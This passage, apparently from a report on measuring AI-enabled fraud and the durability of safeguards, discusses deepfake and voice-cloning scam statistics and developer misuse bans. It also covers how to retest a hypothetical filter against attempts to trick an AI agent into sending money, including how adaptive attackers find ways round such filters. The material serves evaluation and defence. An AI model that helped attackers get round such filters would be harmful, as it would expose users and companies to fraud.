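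Mengesha and colleagues think the apparent 57% improvement in the first pair of numbers is mostly noise, because the size of the company is unknown in most cases and different organisations contribute data each year. They also noticed that 87% of the recorded incidents at large companies in the first year, and 96% in the second, were successful breaches. This is probably because banks deal with failed attacks internally and never report them to Verizon's sources, rather than because almost every attack on a big bank works. Without the failed attacks there is no exposure figure, so the researchers list the trend as unclassifiable.

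There is better data on harm from investment scams that use deepfakes (fake videos, images or voices made with AI). The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but victims often can't tell when it was used, so it isn't clear how many cases involved deepfakes. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation, so the true number of investment frauds could be about 20 times higher.

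Again the number of attempts is missing, and the answer depends on it. Complaints rose by a factor of about 1.5:

- If scammers made 1.2 times as many attempts in 2025, the success rate per attempt rose by about a quarter.
- If they made three times as many, it halved.

People's defences got worse in the first case and much better in the second. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would suggest that people are learning to spot the scams. But they don't trust the estimate enough to classify this case either.

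For fraud with cloned voices, they can reach a classification only by counting everyone a scammer could reach instead of everyone scammers targeted. They call this a weak denominator. The number of US adults who use the internet, for example, has been stable at about 249 million since 2023. Dividing the number of victims by a figure that hardly changes gives the same trend as counting victims, so the analyst can't tell whether a safeguard made each attempt less likely to succeed.

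AI developers can see some of the missing attempts, because requests to a hosted model pass through their servers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published reports on people who misused their models. Verizon's 2026 report used Anthropic data on 793 users who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user had asked for help with about 15 attack techniques.

These reports are useful for learning what attackers want from AI, but they are a poor measure of whether bans work. A developer that bans someone may recognise them if they open another account, but it can't follow them to a competitor's model or to one they run on their own computer. It also rarely learns whether an attack hurt anyone. If Anthropic caught 400 such users next year instead of 793, the bans might have discouraged people, or attackers might have moved elsewhere or got better at hiding. The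 police had the same difficulty with booters, because they could infer little about the number of attacks from a collapse in traffic to the targeted sites.

Incident databases can't fill this gap at present. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most AIID records lack the optional labels for details such as the attacker's intent. But researchers could copy the decoys by setting up several thousand phone numbers and email addresses that belong to nobody, and recording how many cloned voices and AI-written scams arrive each month. This would miss scams aimed at particular people, such as a call to a grandmother in her grandson's voice, but it would give a rough count of mass attempts without relying on victims or the companies whose safeguards are in question.

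### Findings that carry a date

Laboratory tests of AI safeguards have a related weakness. Research has repeatedly found that defences which do well against a fixed set of attacks do worse once the attacker can adapt to them. A figure such as "stops 95% of attacks" is therefore incomplete without a date and a description of the attacks. For an invented filter that stops people from tricking an AI agent into sending them money, a fuller record might look like this:

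- **Result:** the filter stopped 95% of 500 attempts.
- **Date and version:** January 2027, version 3 of the filter, with the model the company used that month.
- **Threat:** outsiders with no inside knowledge, who could make up to 20 attempts per account. The techniques have the names used in MITRE's ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI.
- **Not tested:** attackers with a copy of the filter, and requests in languages other than English.
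- **Use at the time:** 5% of the company's customers.
- **Next test:** July 2027, or sooner if the company changes the model, someone publishes a way round the filter, or the share of customers using it doubles.

The last condition is there because a safeguard that protects few targets may not yet be worth an attacker's effort to defeat. MFA kept working well while its use grew fivefold, but a filter that anyone can probe for free may not.

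To measure decay, it is better to track the share of attacks that get through than the share that the safeguard stops. Suppose 5% get through in January and 10% in July. Effectiveness has slipped only from 95% to 90%, assuming every attack would succeed without the filter, but the harm from the same number of attacks has doubled. If failures keep doubling every six months, the company can work out how long the finding remains usable:

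months until the limit = 6 × log₂(highest acceptable failure rate ÷ current failure rate)

A company that can accept a 15% failure rate would have about nine and a half months from January (6 × log₂ 3), or three and a half from the July test. But two tests are weak evidence of a trend, and the failure rate can jump suddenly when someone shares a new attack method. The formula is best used to set the longest time a company should allow between tests.

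Each retest should include the original attacks and new ones from testers who know how the filter works, because the two results together help show why the filter got worse. In each row of this example, 5% of the original attacks got through in January.

| January's attacks, repeated in July | New attacks in July | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% get through | 5% get through | No sign of decay |
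| 5% | 25% | Attackers could now find ways round the filter |
| 20% | 20% | A change to the product weakened the filter |
| 1% | 25% | The company fixed the known attacks and little else |

A company that repeated only its January attacks would see an improvement in the last row, even though a determined attacker would now succeed one time in four. Testers also need about 430 attempts in each test to have the usual 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%.

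Tests can't show what attackers do in practice. To learn that, a company would have to record attempts and successes each month, by technique and by version of the safeguard, and estimate how many successes it missed. Microsoft's study of MFA shows one way to make that estimate, which is to have specialists review random samples of accounts by hand and then scale up what they find. Repeating the study every year with the same method would show whether MFA was becoming less effective, and how quickly. An AI developer could do the same with a random sample of its agents' payments.
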